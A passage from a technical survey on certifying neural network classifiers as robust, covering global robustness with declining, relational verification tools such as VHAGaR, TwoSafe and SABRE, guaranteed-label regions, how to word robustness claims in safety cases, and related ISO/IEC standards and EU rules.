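In principle, a classifier could use any method of certifying single examples to decide when to decline, if the method is fast enough to run on every input. But each randomised smoothing certificate has a small probability of being wrong, so a claim about every pair of inputs would no longer be certain. Leino and colleagues instead use the layer-by-layer method to calculate one set of rate bounds for the whole input space in advance.

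To keep these bounds small, they treat ⊥ as an extra class that is never the correct answer. Standard training then penalises the network both for choosing a wrong class and for declining to answer, which pushes it towards larger margins and lower rates. They could train a large network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, in hours.

Leino and colleagues prove that a single rate bound for all inputs need not give much worse certificates than a separate bound around each example. If a classifier can certify some finite set of examples with separate bounds, another classifier exists that gives them the same labels and certifies them all with one bound. This second classifier's boundary runs midway between neighbouring examples with different labels, and its score grows steadily with the distance from that boundary. They concede that training may not find such a classifier, and that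 the calculated bound may be looser than the true one.

### Counting only confident inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the classifier as it is and restrict the claim. For a given class and type of change, a classifier meets their condition at a margin of δ if every input it assigns to that class with a confidence margin of at least δ keeps its label after any such change. They look for the smallest δ at which the condition holds. A developer can also allow some confusions, such as letting a changed picture of a dog be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

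For the one-feature classifier, the margin is the absolute value of the score. Moving x by up to 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.0932, so every input with a margin above 0.0932 keeps its label. This claim covers every training point except 0.7, which has a margin of only 0.0050, so it covers four of the five.

The program VHAGaR finds lower and upper limits on the smallest δ. If it finds an input with a margin of 5 whose label changes, δ is more than 5. If it proves that the label can't change for any input with a margin of 8 or more, δ is at most 8. The program can stop at any time and report both limits.

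VHAGaR encodes the search as a mixed-integer program, like the one for single examples, except that the original input is now unknown too. To shrink the problem, it uses relations between the original and the changed input. For example, if a change affects only nine pixels, any neuron that doesn't depend on those pixels has the same value for both inputs. It also runs attacks to find vulnerable inputs with large margins, which quickly raises the lower limit.

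Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on networks for handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a three-hour limit per run. The gap between its two bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and it was about 131 times as fast. In one test, they asked how confident a network had to be that a digit was a 2 to guarantee that blackening the central three-by-three square would not change the label to 3. VHAGaR found the exact value, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6.

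In the same test, sampling images from a dataset or at random gave a lower limit of only about a third of the true value. A developer who used that figure as a safe threshold would have wrongly promised that some images' labels were stable.

A gap of 1.9 is hard to judge on its own because raw scores have no natural scale. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label unchanged but makes δ ten times as large. To make the result meaningful, the developer has to report how many realistic inputs have a margin above δ.

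### Confidence on one side or both

Confidence can also mean the highest softmax score. Athavale and others (2024) proposed requiring that, if this score is above a threshold τ at x, every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this version asymmetric because only x has to be confident. They add a weaker, symmetric version, which requires two inputs within ε of each other to have the same label only if both scores are above τ.

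In one example, a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, but changing a few pixels makes it label the picture "cat" with 60% confidence. At a threshold of 80%, the asymmetric version forbids this, while the symmetric version allows it because a system that rejects labels below 80% confidence would not act on "cat".

The symmetric version is the same condition as global robustness with declining, for a classifier that declines whenever its confidence is τ or lower. Both require that no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels that the system would act on. The symmetric version therefore suits a system that doesn't act on labels with confidence of τ or lower. If the system acts on every label, however low the confidence, the symmetric version doesn't protect it in the dog example.

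In the one-feature classifier, with the margin as the measure of confidence and a radius of 0.1, the symmetric version needs a threshold of about 0.0466, half of what the asymmetric version needs. The two claims treat some inputs differently:

| Input x | Label | Margin | Symmetric claim, or declining | Asymmetric claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2746 | covered | covered |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.0322 | declined | left out |
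| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0050 | declined | left out |
| 0.76 | 1 | 0.0610 | covered | left out |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.2846 | covered | covered |

The input 0.76 can move to 0.66, where the label is different, so the asymmetric claim can't include 0.76. The symmetric claim can include it because the classifier's margin at 0.66 is too small for a system with this threshold to act on the label.

Both versions are automatically true if no input reaches the threshold, because they then cover no inputs. Dividing all scores by a constant can produce this result. The picture with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 had a softmax score of 0.66 for "cat". Dividing all three scores by ten leaves the label as "cat" but lowers the softmax score to 0.37. A network altered in this way could satisfy the claim at almost any threshold without being any more robust. Dividing the scores does not help a network satisfy global robustness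 with declining by rate bounds, because the rate bounds shrink along with the scores.

### Following two inputs at once

To check such a claim, a program has to consider every pair of nearby inputs, and bounding each run of the network separately gives loose bounds on how much the outputs differ. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of a tiny network that receive exactly the same input. The outputs must be equal, but subtracting their separate bounds only shows that they differ by at most 1. Tracking the difference itself from layer to layer shows that it is 0.

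Their program, TwoSafe, does this with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points that one can reach from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by a limited amount. For a feature between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, TwoSafe describes all the pairs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared term moves both inputs together over most of the range, and the separate terms let them differ by up to 0.1. TwoSafe passes both sets and their difference through the network, then checks whether the results leave room for two confident, conflicting labels. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the range of a, b or c and tries again. Simply cutting the input range in half could miss a pair with one input on each side of the cut.

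The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each claim within two hours. Every feature could change by up to ε:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
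| Recognising activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The lowest threshold tested was 0.6. The program from the 2024 work had only handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. On the three larger networks here, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

This is a large advance, but the number of ReLUs alone doesn't explain which networks were easy to verify. At a threshold of 0.6 and a radius of 0.001, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric claim for the activity network in 1.4 seconds but timed out on the much smaller particle network. The activity network's developers had trained it with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero, which is known to help with other verification problems.

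The aircraft result needs more caution. Verification took up to 6,914 seconds and covered only part of the input space, because three of the five input variables were confined to narrow ranges. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach the required confidence, to rule out empty claims. They found some for every network except this one, so the aircraft claim may not cover any inputs.

### Limiting how much the scores change

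One can also drop the label from the claim. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require that for any two inputs within a given distance of each other in a region D, every score changes by less than a fixed amount. With ε for the distance and δ for the change in score, the condition is

for all x₁ and x₂ in D: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ every score differs by less than δ between x₁ and x₂

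This condition extends standard robustness, defined earlier for a single example, to every input in D. A ReLU network can satisfy it even across its decision boundary, because its scores are continuous and change at a limited rate. If no score changes by more than L per unit of distance, the condition holds for every radius below δ/L. In the one-feature classifier, L is about 0.932, so the scores of any two inputs up to 0.1 apart differ by at most about 0.0932.

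The label can still change, as it does between 0.69 and 0.70 in the one-feature classifier. A limit on how much the scores can change guarantees the same label only where the margin is large enough, so a guarantee about labels is again restricted to confident inputs. The limit is more useful by itself when the output is a quantity. If a network controls a car's acceleration, an engineer wants a guarantee that similar traffic situations lead to similar acceleration.

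The condition is also easy to satisfy if δ is large or if the developer divides all the scores by a large constant. To judge whether a limit of 0.01 is strict, the reader needs to know how far apart the scores of different classes usually are.

Katz and colleagues proposed this claim but could check it only for networks with a few dozen neurons. Their tests on aircraft collision avoidance therefore used a local version. They took one network with 300 ReLUs, which turns data about two aircraft into advice for the pilot, and chose five arbitrary inputs. They then checked whether any score could change by δ or more within a distance of 0.018:

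| Permitted change δ | Inputs that passed | Longest check on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 of 5 | 25 minutes |
| 0.02 | 4 of 5 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 10.6 hours |

Five machines running in parallel cut the longest check to about 2.5 hours. These results support claims about five neighbourhoods but do not establish the global property for the network.

By 2026, programs could check the version for all pairs of inputs on larger networks, though often only in small regions. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, also track the differences between two runs. If a neuron's input differs by d between the runs, its ReLU output differs by an amount between 0 and d. When the sign of d is unknown, simple bounds must cover both signs and include many combinations that can't occur. Their program, SABRE, splits the problem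 into one case where d is negative and one where it is positive.

In a tiny example, splitting on the state of one neuron in a single run shows that the output difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of the difference instead narrows this to between −0.067 and 0.15. Fukuda and colleagues tested the idea on 817 problems. SABRE first ran RaVeN, an existing program that calculates bounds without splitting, and then worked on what was left:

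| Test set | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together they solved 319 problems, or 39%. On the aircraft problems, SABRE added 67 solutions, while splitting on individual neurons instead added at most 12. On CIFAR-10, splitting on neurons added up to 31 and SABRE added 23. SABRE did worse there because of the smallest radius, 1/256, where it solved 5 problems and the alternatives solved 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the alternatives solved 4.

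For the image networks, Fukuda and colleagues' "global" property covers only images close to one chosen image. Each pixel may differ from the chosen image by at most 12/256, and the limit is lower in most of the problems. The claim is stronger there than standard robustness at the chosen image, because it compares every pair of nearby images. But it leaves out nearly all other images, so it is better described as bounded score change around a particular image.

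### How hard it is to check all pairs

In worst-case complexity, these checks are no harder than checking one example. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) relates the difficulty of checking a property to the "for all" and "there is" in its definition. Local robustness is defined with "for all x′", and a claim about every pair with "for all x and x′", so neither alternates between "for all" and "there is". If the distance and the conditions on the scores are linear, both are therefore in coNP by Wurm's argument, as is the problem of proving a single example robust. A single pair of inputs can refute the global claim, and anyone can check the pair by running the classifier twice.

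In practice, the difference is large. Katz and colleagues point out that the program has to represent two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and two copies have up to 2⁶⁰⁰. A larger region also leaves more combinations to check, because fewer neurons stay active or inactive throughout it.

Fukuda and colleagues' experiments show this effect. Two copies of their fully connected MNIST network contain 2,068 ReLUs. When an eighth of the input features could change, an average of 17 ReLUs were unstable, and SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems. When all the features could change, 406 were unstable, and SABRE solved 24.

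### Regions with one guaranteed label

A developer may not need a claim about the whole input space if a few regions contain the inputs that matter. In 2018, Gopinath, Katz, Păsăreanu and Barrett presented DeepSafe, which looks for such regions in labelled data. It groups nearby examples with the same label, draws a region around each group, and uses a verification program to check whether the network gives that label throughout the region. If the program finds a counterexample, the region is too large or the network is wrong there. DeepSafe can also check a weaker guarantee, that no input in the region gets a particular unwanted label.

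A network's active neurons can also define the regions. Athavale and colleagues describe work by Geng and others, who group inputs that activate the same neurons and check that all inputs in a group get the same label. In a ReLU network, every score is a linear function of the input within such a group, so each check is comparatively easy.

Guaranteed regions are consistent with the impossibility proof because the classifier returns only one label in each region. The one-feature classifier gives label 0 to every input from 0 to 0.69 and label 1 to every input from 0.70 to 1, so two simple proofs cover 99% of the interval from 0 to 1.

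But guaranteeing the label throughout a region doesn't make the classifier robust near the region's edge. The input 0.69 is in a guaranteed region but is only 0.01 from an input with the other label. A guarantee of local robustness at radius ε can therefore cover only inputs at least ε from the edge. If x can only range from 0 to 1, no margin is needed at those two ends, so at a radius of 0.1 the guarantee covers inputs from 0 to 0.59 and from 0.80 to 1.

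In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a classifier designed to detect early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The classifier distinguishes normal operation from four kinds of anomaly, labelled A to D for confidentiality, each with three levels of urgency.

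The classifier uses a model of friction to turn measurements of speed and torque into a few averages and two histograms. Thresholds on the averages detect anomalies A and B. Two neural networks, each with ten hidden neurons, take the histograms as input and detect C and D. These networks are small enough for Marabou to reach an answer for every example.

Longuet and colleagues first checked local robustness around individual recordings. With specialists' help, they chose realistic disturbances, such as random noise, a slow drift and missing data. They then defined sets of inputs for which the networks' classification is certain. These sets give a guarantee for particular classes that doesn't depend on resemblance to any one recording.

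Such a guarantee could be valuable for urgency levels, which the classifier has trouble telling apart. In the validation data, it detected every case of anomaly D but assigned 19.2% of middle-level cases to the highest level and 14.4% of highest-level cases to the middle one. Engineers on the ground could trust the reported level more if they knew that a histogram lay in a region where the network always gives the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, since the proof establishes only which label the network returns.

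The proofs also start from the histograms rather than the measurements. Longuet and colleagues say they could not verify the whole algorithm because it was not designed for verification. A tiny change in a measurement can move a friction value from one bar of the histogram to the next, so the complete classifier may not be robust even if the network is.

In higher dimensions, regions can also miss many inputs. If 20 independent features are each spread evenly over their range, a box that covers 90% of every range contains only about 12% of the inputs. The developer therefore has to measure how often real inputs fall inside the guaranteed regions. If a region is a box, the developer can easily check whether a new input is inside it by comparing each feature with two limits.

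### What the claims leave out

| Claim | What it leaves out | How a developer could satisfy it trivially |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness with declining | inputs that get no label | decline every input |
| Stable labels for confident inputs | inputs below the threshold | make the classifier unsure of everything |
| Bounded change of scores | the label | divide all scores by a large constant |
| One label in each region | inputs outside the regions | choose tiny regions |

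Three of these claims can extend to images that look like static, but they don't require the classifier to respond sensibly to them. In the one-feature classifier, an input of 1,000 is extremely far from all the training data, yet the classifier labels it with an enormous margin. Its score is about 931, more than 3,000 times the score of the training point 1.0. Leino and colleagues say that ideally a classifier would decline only inputs unlike the real data, but their rule declines inputs near the boundary without testing whether they resemble the real data, so the classifier can still label static confidently.

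Meaningless inputs can also make a classifier look less robust than it is on real photographs. If an allowed perturbation changes the label of one pattern of static with a large margin, the threshold that VHAGaR reports rises, even if a much lower threshold would be enough for every real photograph.

Under global robustness with declining, an attacker can still push an input into the band where the classifier gives no answer. In the one-feature classifier with a global radius of 0.1, the input 0.80 gets label 1, but moving it to 0.74 makes the classifier decline. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to disable the system or overload the people who review declined cases, rather than change one label into another. An attacker can similarly lower an input's confidence below a threshold or move it out of a guaranteed region.

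Developers can also measure how many examples resist attacks that try to make the classifier decline. An attacker who moves an input by up to ε can't make the classifier decline if the input starts more than 1.5ε from the boundary, because the changed input is still more than ε/2 away. In the one-feature classifier, four of the five training points meet this condition at ε = 0.1. If the same set of rate bounds applies to all inputs, an input certified at 1.5ε still has the certificate it needs after the attacker changes it. The share of examples that are classified correctly and certified at 1.5ε is therefore a lower limit on the share that keep a correct answer under attack.

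How large the network can be depends mainly on how precise the claim has to be. TwoSafe covered the full input space of a network with 500 ReLUs. SABRE worked on networks with up to 9,518 neurons, but for images it covered only small regions. Using rate bounds to decide when to decline works for much larger networks, including Hu and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers. The same bounds also give a safe confidence threshold for such networks, though it is usually higher than necessary. Programs such as VHAGaR are useful for finding a lower threshold for an existing network that wasn't trained to have small rate bounds.

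## Writing and judging a robustness claim in safety-critical use

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operational domain. This domain is the set of inputs and conditions for which an authority has approved the system. If the evidence includes the sentence "the classifier is robust", the reader can't tell which inputs the claim covers or what anyone checked.

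The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a goal that is too vague. A network can meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on the inputs chosen. The suggested improvement adds that the inputs come from the same domain and that developers choose metrics from a list. But it still doesn't specify how unlike the training data the inputs may be, or what score is good enough.

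### The parts of a complete claim

The claim should first identify the exact classifier by the version of its weights, the number format, the hardware, and the steps that prepare the input. Preparation can change the radius. Many image systems, for example, divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, a certified radius of 0.05 for the prepared image is a radius of only 0.0125 in the camera's own values. If the proofs leave out the preparation, as in the spacecraft study, the claim has to include that limitation.

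The next part of a robustness claim gives the number of examples, their source and how the developers drew them. The draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), recommends test data that are semantically independent of the training data. A test picture taken a second after a training picture of the same junction would not qualify, even if the files differ. The draft also allows developers to divide the data into regions, but they have to justify the division so that it doesn't skew the result.

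A robustness claim needs to state its reference label explicitly because usage varies even within one paper. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness with the true label but the maximal safe radius with the classifier's own label. If the classifier gets an example wrong, local robustness in their sense fails there at every radius, while the maximal safe radius can still be large.

The justification for the distance and the radius should describe the same change as the neighbourhood does. For the noisy camera from earlier, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 covers about 99.8% of the images produced by adding its noise to a given image. But a test image already contains noise, so a second picture of the same scene differs from it by about 1.4 times as much, and covering the same percentage requires a radius of about 0.07. Cullen and colleagues add that a radius of, say, 2 means little by itself, because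 the neighbourhood might contain every other example in the dataset or none. Reporting the radius together with the typical distance between examples would help.

The claim then includes the verification program, its version and the time limit per example. For randomised smoothing, it also includes the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the error probability of each certificate. These details are followed by separate counts of examples that were proved robust, had a counterexample or remained undecided, then by an interval for future inputs and a description of the inputs to which it applies.

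The last part lists what the developers do not claim, and it is easy to forget to include backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, planted through the training data, that makes a network return an attacker's chosen label when it appears. A sticker-like pattern changes a few pixels by a lot, so an image containing it can lie outside every neighbourhood that the developers checked. Wurm proves that detecting such patterns, when each feature of the pattern can take only certain values, is in the worst case one complexity level harder than certifying robustness. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong, no method can determine in every case whether such a pattern exists using a manageable number of robustness checks.

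Faults in the stored weights are also a separate problem. For instance, radiation can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, and the network is then no longer the one the developers certified.

### Rewriting "the classifier is robust"

Suppose that the invented evaluation of 10,000 examples concerned a traffic-light classifier for the noisy camera. With a few more invented details, a complete claim could be:

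> This claim concerns version 4.1 of the traffic-light classifier, running on the vehicle's own processor. Its input is a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1 and no further preprocessing. The test team drew one image at random from each of 10,000 drives in the approved region, 9,000 by day and 1,000 by night. The developers used none of these images to train or select the classifier. For each image, the team checked whether every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 gets the same label as the original. Adding the camera's measured noise to an image keeps it within this distance about 99.8% of the time. A complete verification program, limited to five minutes per image, proved the property for 9,120 images (8,460 by day and 660 by night), found a counterexample for 610 and reached no verdict for 270. The classifier labelled 9,640 images correctly, including 9,010 of the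 9,120 with a proof. With 95% confidence, the program would certify between 90.6% and 91.8% of new images from the same mix of drives. The team makes no claim about snow, dirt on the lens, rotated images, deliberate attacks, backdoors, memory faults or any other version of the classifier.

A summary for managers can be much shorter, but it should keep the radius, the number of test images and the result for night driving, which the overall figure doesn't show.

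### Four common misstatements

A few careless words can also turn a correct result from the same evaluation into a false claim. The last row uses a separate example, a smoothed classifier with a certified radius of 0.5.

| Misstatement | Correct version |
|---|---|
| The classifier is robust to camera noise. | The program proved local robustness at 9,120 of 10,000 test images. |
| 93.9% of the test images are robust. | 91.2% are proved robust, and 2.7% are undecided. |
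| The classifier gives the right label for 91.2% of the images, even with noise. | The label is constant for at least 91.2%, and both constant and correct for at least 90.1%. |
| The network has a certified radius of 0.5 at this image. | The smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.5 at this image, with a stated error probability. |

The first misstatement presents test results as a global property, and it would be false even if all 10,000 images had a certificate. Anyone who can run the classifier can refute global robustness at a radius of 0.05 within minutes by bisecting between a picture it labels "red" and one it labels "green".

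At most 93.9% of the sample is robust. The developers misstate this figure if they present it as the share they have shown to be robust.

A report that presents stability as correctness doesn't show readers that 110 images have a certificate and a wrong label. If one of them is a red light labelled "green", small changes to the image can't correct the label. Taking ten pictures in a row and using the majority label is then unlikely to help, although it often would if the errors came from random noise. ISO/IEC 24029-1 also distinguishes the two ideas. It uses "robust" to mean that a system maintains its performance, and notes that neither stability nor robustness implies the other.

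A smoothed classifier's certificates don't apply to the original network. But the smoothed classifier is slow, so a team may install the original to save time and still credit it with the certificates. If each label takes 100 runs of the network, for example, labeling 30 camera images per second takes 3,000 runs per second. The certificates can also be wrong. If each has an error probability of 0.001, up to about ten of 10,000 can be expected to be wrong.

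### Placing the boundary where a wrong answer does less harm

The designer can't remove the decision boundary but can often choose where to put it. Suppose that label 1 in the one-feature classifier means that a machine must stop, and label 0 means that it may continue. With the switch at 0.6946, lowering the training point 0.7 by 0.01 turns "stop" into "continue". If the designer moves the switch to 0.45, no change of up to 0.2 can turn either of the two "stop" examples into "continue". But a change of up to 0.2 can now turn the examples at 0.3 and 0.4 into unnecessary stops.

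The distance between the classes doesn't rule this out, because it limits the radius only if examples of both classes have to be robust, and here only the "stop" examples do.

How far to move the boundary depends on how the harms compare. In the earlier example of two equally common Gaussian classes centred at −2σ and +2σ, if the upper class is dangerous and missing a dangerous input does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, expected harm is lowest with the boundary where an input is 100 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. That point is −(ln 100)/4 times σ, or about −1.15σ.

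| Switch at | Dangerous inputs missed | Missed if someone can move them by 0.5σ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| −1.15σ | 0.08% | 0.4% | 19.8% |

Moving the switch cuts the expected harm to about an eighth, but nearly one harmless input in five now causes an alarm. That false alarm rate may be fine for scans that a doctor will review anyway. In a car, a false alarm can make it brake suddenly in front of a lorry, so the less harmful answer can depend on the traffic.

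It is often obvious which misclassification an attacker wants. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) gives the example of a spammer, who wants a filter to let spam through and never tries to get a harmless message blocked. The paper therefore asks for certificates only for the sensitive class, here spam, and for high ordinary accuracy on everything else.

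His method relies on convex functions, which never fall below their tangents. For example, the score g(x) = x² − 1 is convex, and a positive score means "spam". At x = 2 the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the tangent reaches zero after a distance of 3/4 = 0.75. The score can't reach zero any sooner, so the classifier is locally robust there at any radius below 0.75. The actual distance to the boundary is 1.

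The same calculation fails for the other class. At x = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the tangent again reaches zero at a distance of 0.75, but the label changes at a distance of 0.5. The method therefore gives certificates for only one class, which is enough for the spam filter.

In general, the network first transforms the input with a function φ whose rate of change is at most L, then applies a convex function g. The certified radius is

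g(φ(x)) / (L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖)

where ∇g is the gradient, the counterpart of the slope for several features. The length of the gradient has to suit the chosen distance. Calculating this takes milliseconds, but the restriction to convex functions can cost accuracy. When Pfrommer left out the transformation φ, his network reached only 73.4% on its own training pictures of cats and dogs. He also proves that a convex classifier exists that gets all of them right, so the limit seems to lie in training.

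A system with more than two classes needs separate checks for its most harmful confusions. If a program stops once it finds that a small change to a picture of a red light can get it labeled "yellow", it hasn't established whether a small change to the same picture can also get it labeled "green".

### Checking the distance at run time

A running system needs a fast certificate for each input, such as the Lipschitz certificate, because test results don't show whether the current input is near the boundary. If the certified radius is smaller than the largest disturbance the designer expects, the system gives no answer.

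This works even though the system receives only the disturbed input. If disturbances move an input by at most ε and the received input has a certified radius of at least ε, the undisturbed input is within that radius and gets the same label. In the one-feature classifier, a received value of 0.80 is about 0.105 above the switch. If disturbances are at most 0.1, the original value was between 0.70 and 0.90, where every input gets label 1.

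The designer also has to know how often the system declines to answer and for how long. If a run-time check certified 91.2% of the pictures from a car's camera that takes 30 per second, the system would decline two or three pictures per second on average. These would rarely be spread evenly, because consecutive pictures are similar. The system might answer for every picture for an hour and then for none for several seconds at a junction with a low sun. Its fallback has to work for the longest such gap, and the length of that gap can't be worked out from the certified fraction.

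### Defining a fallback

The simplest fallback is to put the system in a safe state, for example by stopping a machine. The state has to be safe in the situation where the system enters it, and the system must be able to reach it in time. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a tunnel creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

A second sensor helps if it fails in different situations from the first. If a camera and a radar each give no usable answer 5% of the time, and they fail independently, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If heavy rain causes most of the failures in both, the joint rate can be close to 5%. Two networks that receive the same camera image are even less independent, since image changes that Szegedy's team computed to cause errors in one network also caused errors in others.

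Handing over to a person takes time. A distracted driver may need more than five seconds to understand the situation, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in five seconds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also warn that people naturally trust automation too much. A driver who has rarely had to intervene may not be watching when the system hands over.

### The fallback has a boundary too

Declining adds a new boundary between inputs that the system answers and inputs that it declines. If ⊥ counts as another label, the whole system is a function with at least two outputs on the same connected set of inputs, so the proof in small steps applies to it unchanged. For example, in the one-feature classifier with a global radius of 0.1, the system labels 0.644 as 0 but declines 0.645.

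Declining is useful because the two actions on either side of this new boundary can both be safe. Suppose that a car drives on at green, brakes at red, and slows down while it consults a second sensor if the classifier declines:

| Outputs at neighbouring inputs | Actions | What has to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| "green" and "red" | drive on or brake | driving on when the light may be red |
| "green" and ⊥ | drive on or slow down | slowing down at a green light with traffic behind |
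| ⊥ and "red" | slow down or brake | slowing down at a red light with enough room left to stop |

If the classifier cannot decline to answer, the car faces the situation in the first row, which careful driving cannot make safe. Global robustness with declining rules out that situation for inputs up to ε apart and leaves the other two, which the designer can deal with. In the last row, the second sensor may need up to two seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time. The car must therefore start consulting the sensor at least 28 metres before the last point at which it could still brake in time.

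Near the boundary, noise can also make the system switch between answering and declining from one picture to the next. Using two thresholds prevents rapid switching. For example, the system could stop answering when the certified radius falls below 0.05 and resume only when it rises above 0.08. Both thresholds are still boundaries, though, and the actions on either side of each have to be safe. Adding another monitor to decide when to trust the first one also creates a new boundary with the same requirement.

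A system can make the decision boundary less important by changing its actions gradually. A car that slows in proportion to the drop in its classifier's confidence margin behaves almost identically for two nearly identical pictures. But the car eventually either crosses the stop line or doesn't, which is again a choice between two discrete outcomes.

Whether the car stays out of danger depends on a sequence of decisions, so checking one label at a time can't settle it. Part 2 of the standards series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers this under reachability. The developer models how each action changes the surroundings, then checks whether the system can ever reach a failure state, such as a collision. The result depends on the accuracy of that model.

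### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes local from global robustness. Local properties concern one sample from the test data, such as a picture of a car that should still get the label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The standard lists as a drawback that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. Global properties hold for all possible inputs. They are easiest to specify when each feature has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because developers can then list the valid values.

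The standard also has a stability criterion, for which developers must define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The criterion has to hold throughout the stated domain, not just on a set of examples, so a classifier must make one particular decision for every input in that domain. No useful traffic-light classifier could do this over its whole operational domain, which contains both red and green lights. The criterion makes sense only where a single answer is right, such as in one neighbourhood or in a region with one guaranteed label. The standard recommends it for domains where the expected answer is known to be similar. The 9,120 certificates of the invented evaluation therefore establish stability in 9,120 small domains, but not in the operational domain as a whole.

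Part 1 of the series is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. Its definition of robustness is as broad as the one in the draft of ISO/IEC 25059, and it matches neither the local nor the global property.

The draft of part 3, dated December 2025, covers statistical methods and has a different distinction, between robustness inside the intended domain and robustness outside it. For example, a speech recogniser for the German of Germany might face background noise, which is inside its domain, or Austrian speakers, who are outside it. The draft would require developers to do several things that a list of certificates doesn't cover:

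- justify the thresholds that count as a pass
- test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
- collect new data regularly during operation and check them against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high

It also recommends a new assessment after a change of hardware or arithmetic. As a draft, it can still change.

In aviation, the machine-learning standard ED-324/ARP6983 uses "stability" for what researchers call local robustness, according to Longuet and colleagues. The European body EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE were still working on the standard when Longuet and colleagues wrote in 2025. A supplier who promises "robustness" to an aircraft manufacturer should therefore check which property the customer means.

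The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning at two levels of automation, in which the system either assists people or works with them. Its main subjects include explainability and learning assurance, which is evidence that developers trained and tested a model properly. EASA's first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, covers the same two levels, as Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported. EASA wrote it in response to the section of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate areas of aviation.

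Article 15, in that section, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness and requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It sets no distance or radius and doesn't distinguish local from global robustness, so a certified fraction can support a claim of compliance but can't establish it alone. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

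ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument. A robustness claim would be part of the evidence in that argument.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. An attacked input can therefore have a certificate too, and a system in use doesn't have the true label that is known in a laboratory. In the one-feature classifier, an attacker can move the value 0.60, which gets label 0, to 0.80, which gets label 1 with a certified radius of about 0.105.

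To do this, the attacker had to move the input by 0.20. An attacker limited to 0.1 couldn't have done it, because a certificate with a radius of at least 0.1 means that no change that small altered the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers with a known limit, so the disagreement is mostly about whether such a limit exists. Engineers can measure one for camera noise. The criticism is convincing for a malware detector to which someone can upload any file, because that attacker has no such limit.

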